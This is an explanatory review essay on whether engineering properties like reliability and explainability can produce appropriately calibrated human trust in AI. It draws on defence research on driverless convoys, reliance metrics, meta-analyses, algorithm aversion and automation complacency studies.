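# Can engineering properties such as robustness and explainability substitute for building human trust in AI systems?

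## What does it mean to build trust into a machine?

Trust in automation is the study of how people come to depend on machines that act or decide for them, and of what goes wrong when they depend on them too much or too little. The field developed around autopilots, ships' navigation and industrial control rooms, and much of its knowledge still comes from them. More recently, it has also covered machine learning systems, which learn from data and whose workings people often cannot follow. Governments and companies that want people to use these systems have mostly tried to make them worth trusting, for example by making them fail less often or explain their outputs. There is disagreement about whether that is enough, and whether it can replace efforts directed at the people themselves.

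The US Army would like to run some of the trucks in its supply convoys without drivers, because every driver on a dangerous road is at risk. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, estimated that a convoy in which soldiers ride in the lead truck and unmanned trucks follow would put 37 per cent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report on military AI for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), considers a soldier who drives one of the manned trucks in such a convoy. That soldier needs to know what a driverless truck will do when it meets an obstacle. It might stop and strand the vehicles behind it, or swerve into the soldier's path. The engineer's remedy is to let the soldier enter a "what-if" query and have the system return the one relevant fact in terms that a driver uses.

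### Trust, reliance and two ways to miss

Whether that feature would produce trust depends on what trust means, and the word has had many uses. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, gave one of the most cited definitions: a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Under this definition, a soldier who watches the truck on a test track from behind a fence is not trusting it, because the soldier has nothing at risk. Konaev and colleagues use a narrower definition, confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do set tasks, though they also cite Lee and See's.

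Reliance is whether the person then follows, checks or ignores the system's output. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the action, but trust doesn't always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

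Trustworthiness, by contrast, consists of the properties of the machine that would justify trusting it for a given task. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, complain that writers on AI often use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. The confusion is especially harmful here, because anyone who treats them as the same has already assumed that building a trustworthy system produces trust. Peters and Visser hold that trustworthiness influences trust but does not determine it, since some people will distrust the best system available and people often trust bad ones.

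Trust is calibrated when its level matches what the system can do in the task and setting at hand. Overtrust, or too much trust, typically leads to what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse, meaning over-reliance on automation. Distrust, or too little trust, typically leads to disuse, in which people reject a system that could have helped them. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Misuse often goes with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it does not flag.

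Everyone in this debate wants appropriate reliance, which means that the person follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, case by case. More trust alone should not be the goal, because if the driverless truck handles obstacles badly, the soldier who trusts it least is the best judge in the convoy. Appropriate reliance is a demanding standard for a human-machine team, in which people and a system work on one task and depend on each other's part.

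### The engineering argument

Konaev and colleagues list six properties that defence researchers try to build into AI systems for the sake of trust.

- Transparency is the extent to which a system shows its operator what it is doing, what it plans, what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is.
- Explainability is a system's capacity to give people reasons for its outputs that they can understand.
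- Auditability is the extent to which experts can trace the data, design and development behind a system, and reconstruct what happened after an accident.
- Reliability is how often a system performs its task correctly under the conditions for which its makers built it.
- Robustness is how well its performance holds up under attack, unusual inputs or changed conditions.
- Responsiveness is its capacity to react and adapt to its users and surroundings.

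A truck that stops for every obstacle on a dry road in clear air is reliable under those conditions. It lacks robustness if it fails to stop when the air is dusty or when an enemy has painted a pattern on a rock to fool it. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards body, uses an international definition of reliability, which covers only a given period and given conditions, so a reliability figure from a test track doesn't show that the truck will be reliable on a mountain pass.

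With these properties in hand, the engineering argument goes through four steps:

1. Specify the property. Developers consult the people who will use the system and write what they need into its requirements. The truck must be able to report what it will do at an obstacle.
2. Build it. The designers put both parts of that capability into the system: extracting the one fact the soldier needs, and expressing it in the soldier's language.
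3. Certify it. Testers check through evaluation, validation and verification that the finished system has the property.
4. Trust follows. The operator, who now works with a system that deserves trust, trusts it to the right degree.

The first three steps come from Konaev and colleagues' account of systems engineering, and the fourth gives the reason for taking them. Few engineers would put it this bluntly, but much work on AI relies on something like it. Peters and Visser write that the many guidelines on trustworthy AI mainly aim to raise users' trust, on the expectation that trustworthiness will do so, and they find that researchers often treat explanations as a means to the same end. Engineers carry out the first three steps by specifying, building and certifying a system, but the fourth is a prediction about other people.

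The argument appeals to engineers and defence planners because they can specify a property in advance and test for it. NIST describes testing and monitoring as the common way to assess whether a deployed system is reliable, and a buyer of a thousand trucks can demand the same result from each. A soldier's attitude can't be written into a requirements document. Konaev and colleagues call trust abstract, subjective and hard to measure directly; researchers study it through questionnaires, behaviour, and even brain activity and facial expressions. Konaev and colleagues suggest that this difficulty helps to explain why defence research favours properties. A better reason to favour them is that people ought not to trust a system that lacks them, so money spent on them is seldom wasted, whatever its effect on anyone's attitude.

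### CSET's reply

Konaev and colleagues accept the first three steps but object to the fourth. They conclude that such engineering is "necessary, but not sufficient" for people to develop trust and calibrate it properly. Both halves of this claim can be tested. They state the second half less firmly in their report's introduction, where they write that technology-centred solutions "may not be sufficient", than in the chapter on military research, where they omit the "may".

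They base the claim on a 2017 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, according to which trust "is not an innate trait of the system" but a relative measure of how an operator experiences and perceives the system's pattern of behaviour. Two soldiers can therefore trust the same truck to different degrees, depending on their age, stress, past experience and the culture of their unit. Features that produce the right level of trust in one team may then fail to do so when a new driver joins. A shorter CSET article on the same research raises the same concern about different mission environments.

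This argument falls short of a proof. It shows only that engineers cannot install trust directly, because trust resides in the person. They might still cause it, just as a pill can relieve pain that resides in the patient. If good properties dependably caused the right level of trust in nearly everyone, the fourth step would stand, even though the trust resides in the soldier rather than the machine. Konaev and colleagues therefore need evidence that the causal connection is unreliable. They offer some, but they concede that much of it concerns older automation that followed fixed rules, and that nobody can easily predict how much machine learning will change things.

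Konaev and colleagues support their complaint about research priorities with a CSET search of the 2020 fiscal year budget documents of the US Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The word "trust" appeared in 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy and in 11 of 287 related to AI, or about 2 per cent and 4 per cent. They attribute the word's rarity partly to the difficulty of measuring trust and partly to AI systems having developed faster than research on the people who work with them.

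In a footnote, Konaev and colleagues caution that the budget descriptions also used other words that signal research related to trust, including assurance, reliability, robustness, explainability and transparency. They regard these as elements of trust but not synonyms for it. The count is therefore a weaker measure of neglect, because a project can study how operators respond to a machine without using the word "trust". But the other words mostly name properties of machines, which slightly supports CSET's claim that the research tilts towards machines. The figures also cover only one year's budget, which is now old.

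CSET does not oppose the engineering, and someone who builds reliable trucks could accept nearly all of its report without changing how they work. Konaev and colleagues say that it is hard to imagine winning operators' trust without the engineering. They decline to recommend one approach over the other, and they want research on human attitudes to "augment and refine" what the engineers do.

### From a property to a person's trust

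*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain what would have to happen for the fourth step to be true. Its trustworthiness assessment model starts from the premise that nobody can see trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues. A cue is anything a person can observe and take as a sign of how trustworthy a system is, such as an accuracy figure in a manual, a company's logo, an error message or a colleague's opinion.

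Schlicker and colleagues adapt the idea from psychological work on how people judge one another. We cannot observe that a stranger is an extravert, so we infer it, rightly or wrongly, from cues such as bright clothes and a lot of talk. Similarly, a system's properties produce cues, which a person detects and interprets to form a judgment of the system's trustworthiness. This perceived trustworthiness matches the system's actual trustworthiness only if the cues are relevant (they go along with the property in question) and available to the person, who must also notice them and give them the right weight.

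Each link can fail. Suppose the driverless truck brakes well for obstacles in clear air but badly in dust, and the convoy is about to enter a dust storm.

The soldier may be relying on a cue unrelated to braking. The truck announces its manoeuvres in a calm, human voice, and the soldier takes the voice as a sign of competence. As Schlicker and colleagues point out, designers can give human-like features to any system regardless of its abilities, yet people trust systems with these features more.

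The right cue may also exist but be unavailable to users. The manufacturer's trials recorded the poor braking, but the results stayed in its files. Schlicker and colleagues note that the quality of training data can likewise be a relevant cue, but users often have no access to it.

Perhaps the manufacturer did put a warning about dust on the display, in pale grey text two menus down. The information is available, but a soldier watching the road under time pressure does not notice it.

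Finally, the soldier may read the warning and give it too little weight. This soldier has followed the truck through dust twice without trouble, and gives those two trips more weight than several hundred trials that other people ran. Schlicker and colleagues cite several studies in which a small sample of personal experience affected lay people's view of a system more than information from large-scale testing did. Personal experience can also make people distrust a good machine. An error when someone first uses a system tends to affect their view of it more than the same error later, so soldiers may avoid a truck for months if it stalls on its first morning.

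In every version of the dust story, the truck performs equally badly in dust, but the soldier overtrusts it for a different reason. The failure of any one of the four conditions is enough to cause overtrust. The model includes no numbers, but if, for illustration, each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about two times in three.

The engineering argument leaves out the soldier's part in this process. Designers directly control the relevance and availability of cues, but the soldier has to detect and interpret them. An engineer can fairly answer that making a warning light brighter is engineering too, and Schlicker and colleagues do recommend displays that make useful cues stand out and misleading ones less noticeable. But they also recommend training, including practice with a system's errors, so that users learn which cues accompany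 a failure. The model does not specify how much design can influence the soldier's detection and interpretation.

It also complicates the third step, certification. On Schlicker and colleagues' account, a system's actual trustworthiness depends both on its characteristics and on the standards of the person who would trust it. A novice who wants a diagnostic system to outperform their own judgement may be well served by 85 per cent accuracy, whereas an expert might need 95 per cent. Even people with the same standard can get different results. Suppose two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, each require a system to classify melanomas, a skin cancer, with 90 per cent accuracy. If it achieves 95 per cent on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin, it is trustworthy only for the first person. A certificate reflects the certifier's standard, so for the soldier it is a second-hand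 cue that still has to be noticed and interpreted.

A soldier who notices every available cue and weighs each one sensibly can still misjudge the truck if the cue that mattered was not available in the cab. Schlicker and colleagues would call that judgement justified but inaccurate. They warn against blaming such a person for poorly calibrated trust when the remedy is to supply the missing cue.

Even someone who accurately judges a machine's trustworthiness may not rely on it. In the model, people become willing to trust a machine once its perceived trustworthiness passes a threshold, which is lower for those who are generally inclined to trust machines. The stakes then affect whether they act on that trust, so a soldier who trusts the truck may still take the wheel on a cliff road.

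The model is a conceptual proposal. Schlicker and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and they leave it to future research to establish how people combine cues and which ones count most. The model is useful for diagnosis because it identifies four places to look when a good system fails to gain trust or a bad one gains it.

### Trust in AI is several things

The engineering argument also assumes that there is a single thing called trust for these properties to produce. Some philosophers deny that machines can be trusted at all. They argue that genuine trust depends on the good will or commitments of the trusted party, and a machine has neither, so we can only rely on it as we rely on a chair. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) treat this question as separate from how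 people actually regard machines. They cite a preprint whose participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Lee and See's definition avoids the philosophers' objection, because an attitude about whether a system will help with a goal doesn't require the system to have good will.

Everett and colleagues conclude that trust in AI "is not one thing" and that it differs between systems, between people, and between situations for the same person. Like Schlicker and colleagues, they hold that people infer trustworthiness from limited signs. They therefore argue that engineers may be able to program a system that is safe and reliable, but "they cannot program trust".

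Their distinction between performance trust (whether a system is able and reliable) and moral trust (whether it is ethical and sincere) is the most awkward one for the engineering argument. Their review cites an unreviewed study of 20 AI systems in which both kinds correlated with overall trust, but their relative strength varied by system. Performance was the stronger indicator for systems such as Google Maps, and morality for systems such as autonomous killer drones. CSET's six properties mostly concern performance and what people can learn about it. So the engineering argument should work better for a supply truck than for an armed drone, because a soldier who thinks it wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill has no reason to change their mind when its error rate falls.

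Even for one person and one system, measuring trust by what the person says can give a different result from measuring it by what they do. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study, also a preprint, in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but then revised their judgements about as much on the advice of either.

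## How can anyone tell whether trust is at the right level?

If people say they distrust an AI adviser but take its advice anyway, it is hard to know whether to measure their trust by what they say or by what they do. Until researchers agree on how to measure trust, nobody can check the fourth step of the engineering argument.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers in which researchers tried to calibrate people's trust in automated systems. Most of the researchers gave people questionnaires, observed their behavior, or did both. A few recorded bodily signals such as brain activity, heartbeat or eye movements. The results can disagree because each method measures something different.

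### What people say

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people. AI researchers most often use a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for older kinds of automation. It has seven statements that express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five that express distrust. People rate each from 1 to 7. Jian and colleagues found an almost perfect negative correlation between trust and distrust, and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one scale. Some researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve into a single score.

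Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether the questionnaire works for AI. Their 1,485 participants each watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and badly in the other. The bad chatbot said the sky was brown, and the bad car didn't seem to slow down for a pedestrian. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, with a similar gap between the cars, so the ratings separated good systems from terrible ones.

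A single scale running from distrust to trust fit the data worse than two separate scales. Scharowski and colleagues wanted a value below 0.06 on one standard index of misfit, and the one-scale model scored 0.157. The two-scale model scored 0.103, which still misses the target, though it reached acceptable values on two other indices. Separating trust from distrust matters because a single averaged score can't distinguish someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references from someone who has never used a chatbot and has no opinion.

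The second scale could be an artifact of wording, because the distrust items are also the negatively worded ones, and people sometimes misread negative wording. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but think theory supports separating trust from distrust anyway. Their participants also watched someone else's encounter with the AI and had nothing at risk, like the soldier behind the fence at the test track, so their ratings may be closer to perceived trustworthiness than to trust.

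Even a flawless questionnaire would not show whether trust is at the right level. The good chatbot made no mistakes in its video, and viewers gave it 4.57 out of 7. Nobody can say whether that was too low, because there is no rule for converting a rating on a seven-point scale into a rate of correct answers.

People can also be wrong about their own experience with a tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but the tasks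 had actually taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

The trial was small and used tools from early 2025, so it does not show whether today's tools slow people down. The forecasts also did not measure trust. But even after finishing the work, experts on familiar tasks were wrong about whether the tools had sped them up or slowed them down. This is a good reason not to rely on users' impressions alone when judging whether a tool deserves their trust.

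A milder mismatch appears in *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI. Most developers in a 2025 survey felt that AI had boosted their work, while activity logs from the company Faros AI showed a steep rise in code review time. By May 2026, Faros's data on 22,000 developers showed lasting individual gains, but review time, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster. These developers may have been right about their own output but unaware of the problems it caused elsewhere.

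### What people do

Observing people's behaviour avoids these problems but creates others. In a 2019 experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, Lai and Tan defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people follow the machine's prediction. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this measures reliance rather than trust. People have many reasons to follow a machine besides trusting it. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that someone may hand work to an automated aid simply to have less to do.

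What people say about relying on an AI system matches what they do to some extent. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-rated reliance on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice at 0.425, which means it accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in their behaviour.

Researchers can record bodily signals continuously, without interrupting the task to ask a question. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues, 2024) used EEG, which picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Its subject was mental workload, which may affect reliance but differs from trust. Other bodily signals can also reflect things other than trust. A soldier's heart may race because the driverless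 truck ahead is behaving oddly or because the road is a likely place for an ambush, and the heart monitor gives the same reading in both cases.

Researchers must compare any measure of trust with what the machine can do. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, they most often check whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one, but people can do this and still trust both systems too much. Other researchers calculate how closely trust rises and falls with reliability, but someone who overreacts to every change in reliability would also score well.

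A better approach is to work out the ideal behaviour and count departures from it, as 18 of the 96 papers did. Jensen and colleagues, for example, rewarded people for finding dangerous vehicles in a set of images quickly and accurately. People could check each image themselves or hand it to an automated aid. From the aid's reliability, the researchers could calculate the ideal number of images to hand over, so they could tell that someone who handed over 18 was relying on the aid too much and someone who handed over 10 too little. But someone could hand over the ideal number and still choose the wrong images.

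### Counting case by case

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that deal with this. The person first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, then makes a final decision. Cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
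- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person held firm, out of those where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

Suppose a soldier looks at 100 photographs of objects on a road and, with advice from an AI, judges whether a truck can safely drive over each one. Both are right in 60 cases, only the soldier in 10, only the AI in 20, and neither in 10. Alone, the soldier would get 70 right and the AI 80.

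A soldier who always follows the AI gets 80 cases right, with relative AI reliance of 100 per cent and relative self-reliance of 0. A more selective soldier switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right (75 per cent) and keeps their own answer in 8 of the 10 where only the soldier is right (80 per cent). With the 60 cases that both get right, that makes 83. Perfect selection would give 90, because both get the other 10 wrong.

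The selective soldier beats the AI because holding firm gains 8 cases and failing to switch loses only 5. In Schemmer and colleagues' general condition for beating the AI, relative self-reliance multiplied by the number of cases where only the person is right must exceed the number where only the AI is right multiplied by the share of those in which the person fails to switch. Their formula leaves out a matching condition for beating the person working alone, which the selective soldier easily meets, gaining 15 cases by switching and losing 2.

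An older scoring method ignores people's first decision and counts how often they end up agreeing with wrong advice. It makes the selective soldier look gullible, because the soldier's final answer matched the AI's in 12 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, even though in ten of those 12 the soldier had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used the older method, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures, and two used a scheme that classifies the AI's influence on each decision as helpful or harmful. Researchers can therefore report quite different amounts of over-reliance for people who behaved identically.

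The two measures also show why higher trust does not always mean better reliance. Suppose an impressive demonstration raises the selective soldier's trust in the AI. The soldier now switches to the AI's answer in 18 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, but keeps their own answer in only 3 of the 10 where only the AI is wrong. The total falls from 83 to 81.

Schemmer and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who reported more trust in the AI had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. The associations were small, and participants rated their trust after the task, so following the AI may have raised their trust rather than the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found the same trade-off with explanations that included examples. They raised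 relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, so reporting only the first result would have made them look like an improvement.

The method has drawbacks. Having to decide first makes people think before they see the advice, but it may also make them cling to their first answer. A driver in a convoy has no time to write down a judgement before each obstacle. Raees and Papangelis add that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people, so we have learned little from these measures so far about soldiers or doctors.

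High relative self-reliance can also make people look better at judging advice than they are. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw advice without explanations kept their first answer in 72 per cent of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took this as a sign that people could recognise bad advice. However, the same participants also kept their first answer in 70 per cent of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, so they were about equally likely to keep it whether or not it was correct.

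### The right amount of reliance in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to separate how much people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to do so. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person's own answer. They then compare the person's score with three others:

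1. The baseline is the best score available from a blanket policy of always following the AI or never following it. For the photographs it is 80.
2. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, and makes the best possible use of them. Suppose for the moment that this is 90.
3. The restricted benchmark is the score of the same ideal decision-maker if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

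The drop from the benchmark to the restricted benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The remaining drop, to the person's actual score, is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark to put them on a common scale, but the raw numbers are easier to follow here.

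The selective soldier followed the AI in 17 of the 30 disagreements and was right to do so in 15 of them. The ideal was to follow it in 20. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI only 17 times would do so only when it was right, and would score 87. The soldier therefore lost 3 cases by relying on the AI too little and 4 by choosing badly when to follow it.

| Soldier | Switches when only the AI is right | Holds firm when only the soldier is right | Total right | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
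|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Selective | 15 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 83 | 3 | 4 |
| Selective, with trust raised | 18 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 81 | 5 | 4 |
| Ideal amount, wrong cases | 14 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 78 | 0 | 12 |
| Perfect selection | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The demonstration raised the selective soldier's trust but did not improve the soldier's ability to tell good advice from bad. The soldier had been relying on the advice slightly too little, and afterward relied on it too much, by a larger margin.

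The soldier who scores 78 is the most troubling for the engineering argument. This soldier follows the AI in exactly 20 of the 30 disagreements, which is the ideal overall amount of reliance, but still does worse than someone who follows it blindly. The usual diagnoses contradict each other. The soldier scored lower than the AI, which suggests relying on it more, but accepted wrong advice 16 times and rejected right advice only 6 times, which suggests relying on it less. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published experiments. People can match their trust to a system's overall accuracy without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

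The benchmark of 90 was generous, because it depended on the photographs containing enough clues to show who is right. If the AI's errors were random, even an ideal decision-maker could do no better than follow it every time and score 80, and the soldier who does so would be relying on it perfectly. The right level of reliance therefore depends on what the person could have known. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, they found that the AI outperformed people by so much that ideal selection barely improved on always following it, so participants had almost no opportunity to show good judgement about when to overrule it.

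Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who gave people questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because Guo and colleagues' main estimate of the benchmark assumes an ideal decision-maker could have known each outcome, but a more cautious estimate led them to the same conclusions. Telling participants how often the AI was right would have corrected only a small part of the problem, because they needed to know which of its answers to doubt.

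## Does a more reliable system get the trust it deserves?

Reliability is the engineering property most likely to produce the right level of trust. A soldier may never read the explanation on a truck's display, but will notice whether the truck stops at obstacles. People who work with a machine see cues about its reliability that are relevant, available and hard to miss, so three of the four conditions in Schlicker and colleagues' model should usually hold.

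### Performance and trust across many experiments

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) averaged the results of earlier research on what makes people trust robots. It drew on 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010, which yielded 21 sets of results detailed enough to use. Ten of these reported correlations with trust, and 11 compared groups of people under different conditions. All the participants had watched or worked with a robot.

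Hancock and colleagues sorted the factors that affect trust into those related to the robot, the person and the environment, which included the task and the team. They separated the robot's performance, such as its reliability and false alarms, from its other attributes, such as personality or human likeness. The group comparisons use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

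| Influence on trust | Average correlation | Average difference between groups (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5 studies) | 0.71 (2 studies) |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.03 (5 studies) | 0.47 (8 studies) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4 studies) | 0.47 (5 studies) |
| Person | 0.09 (7 studies) | −0.02 (2 studies) |

Performance had the strongest association with trust on both measures. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.71 means the average person working with the better robot trusts it more than about 76 per cent of the people working with the worse one trust theirs. Hancock and colleagues concluded that a robot's performance and attributes are the main drivers of trust, and noted that designers can manipulate both directly. Their conclusion is close to the fourth step of the engineering argument.

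The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The figure of 0.71 comes from only two experiments, though they had 554 participants in total and found almost the same effect. The correlation of 0.34 means that performance accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in trust. This correlation also varied greatly between studies, and chance differences between samples explained only about 3 per cent of that variation, so performance must have mattered far more in some settings than in others.

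The result for people is weaker still. The average effect of −0.02 combines two experiments, one with an effect of 0.01 and the other with a large effect of −0.88. That average is possible only if the first experiment had about 97 per cent of the weight, so one of these figures may be a misprint. Because so few researchers had studied human characteristics, Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that these characteristics are unimportant.

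Nearly all the researchers measured trust by asking people about it once, after they had interacted with the robot. Their results therefore show that trust rises with performance, but not whether it rises to the right level.

Hancock and colleagues also describe how soldiers treated robots in the field. The US military sent a combat robot called SWORD to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, and soldiers never used it. A bomb disposal unit, on the other hand, was so pleased with its robot that it named it Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the American medal for wounded soldiers. In both cases soldiers' trust matched the robot's performance, as the engineering argument predicts. But other military robots were never taken out of their boxes, often because they had a bad reputation or looked complicated to operate, so they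 had no chance to earn trust by being reliable.

Later meta-analyses give the other influences a larger role. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), an update of the 2011 analysis, confirmed that the person, the robot and the context all affect trust, and identified more factors in each category. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence: Meta-Analytic Findings* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) covered 65 articles and found the same three kinds of influence on trust in AI systems, including chatbots and automated vehicles. Reliability predicted trust, but so did factors unrelated to how well the system works, such as anthropomorphism (how human it seems).

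Kaplan and colleagues present their results as a way for designers to build systems that "elicit higher or lower levels of trust, as they require". But one co-author, Hancock (2021), warned in *Trust in AI*, his slides for a National Academies workshop, that the model could be used to increase trust "even in Malevolent Systems". He still considered reliability critical but called the rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare".

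### After a visible error

Even if reliability raises trust on average, it may not raise it to the right level in a particular person. In a 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argued that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err, a common reaction that they called algorithm aversion. Konaev and colleagues cite this paper as finding that people often prefer human forecasts even though algorithms generally forecast better. They attribute the aversion partly to users' expectations, which are often high at first, so that an error shocks users and they then underestimate the machine's reliability.

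*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which trust depended directly on users' own estimates of a system's accuracy. Halving the error rate may therefore not increase trust unless users notice the improvement.

Suppose the driverless truck mishandles one obstacle in 500, while a good human driver mishandles one in 100. A soldier sees the truck mishandle one of its first 20 obstacles and insists on a human driver from then on. The convoy will now mishandle five times as many obstacles as it would have with the driverless truck.

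The soldier's reaction may still be reasonable. A truck that fails once in 500 obstacles has only about a 4 per cent chance of failing at least once in its first 20, compared with about 64 per cent for a truck that fails once in 20. If the soldier knows nothing else about the truck, an early failure is strong evidence that it is unreliable. If the soldier has credible records of thousands of trials, a single failure should hardly change their estimate of its reliability. Algorithm aversion is a mistake only when people had good reason to know that the machine was better than they were.

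A manufacturer that sells a thousand excellent trucks also has a problem. About 40 will fail at one of their first 20 obstacles, so about 40 crews will get a bad first impression of a truck that is no worse than the rest. Making the trucks more reliable reduces that number but does not help the crews whose trucks still fail. Those crews need information they believe about how the rest of the fleet is doing.

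Algorithm aversion is also far from universal. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments in economics, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that people do not uniformly distrust algorithms or defer to them. He cites Logg and colleagues (2019), who found that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, a tendency known as algorithm appreciation. A later review by Jussupow and colleagues treats aversion and appreciation as patterns that depend on context rather than as opposite traits.

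Irlenbusch adds that people may reject an accurate system on principle, for example because they want to keep control of a decision or think leaving it to a machine is undignified. Like the soldier who objects to armed drones, they may have judged the system's accuracy correctly.

### After a long run of successes

Success can lead to the opposite problem. When a machine has worked for months, people tend to pay less attention to it, which is known as automation complacency. Konaev and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for evidence that even skilled pilots and air traffic controllers suffer from it. Those used to highly reliable automation were worse at detecting malfunctions when it was in control than when they worked manually.

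The CSET report cites an experiment in which 25 pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747. The researchers introduced errors that the automation did not flag, such as a wrongly loaded altitude clearance or radio frequency. Pilots missed 55 per cent of these errors and other automation failures. When the researchers triggered a false automated warning of an engine fire, every pilot shut down the engine, even though all the other engine readings were normal.

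The fire alarm result is only weak support for automation bias, because we can't tell from the pilots' behaviour how much they believed the alarm. As Konaev and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, a 747 has several engines and can keep flying after losing one. If ignoring a real fire would be 100 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine, a pilot should shut the engine down whenever the chance of a fire is above about 1 per cent. A pilot could therefore be right to shut it down while nearly certain that the alarm was false. Konaev and colleagues suggest that a single-engine jet would have made a better test, but they still count the result as support for automation bias because every other indicator was normal.

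The missed errors are better evidence, because overlooking a wrong altitude has no such justification. But Konaev and colleagues give no comparable figure for pilots flying without automation, so it is hard to know how many of the errors the pilots would have missed anyway.

They also report that more experienced pilots were less likely to detect automation failures, and suggest that dependence builds up as a system proves reliable. That would weaken the engineering argument, because good engineering would itself produce overtrust. But the difference in detection may have another explanation, since experienced pilots may differ from newer ones in other ways, such as when they trained.

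### Does complacency cancel out the gain?

Even if a more reliable system makes its operators complacent, the improvement may matter more than the complacency. A hypothetical system makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases. Its operators are careful and catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 200 get through. Engineers then reduce the errors to 10. The operators become so complacent that they catch only 20 per cent of them, but only 8 get through.

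| System | Errors in 10,000 cases | Share caught by operators | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| Greatly improved | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Moderately improved | 400 | 20% | 320 |
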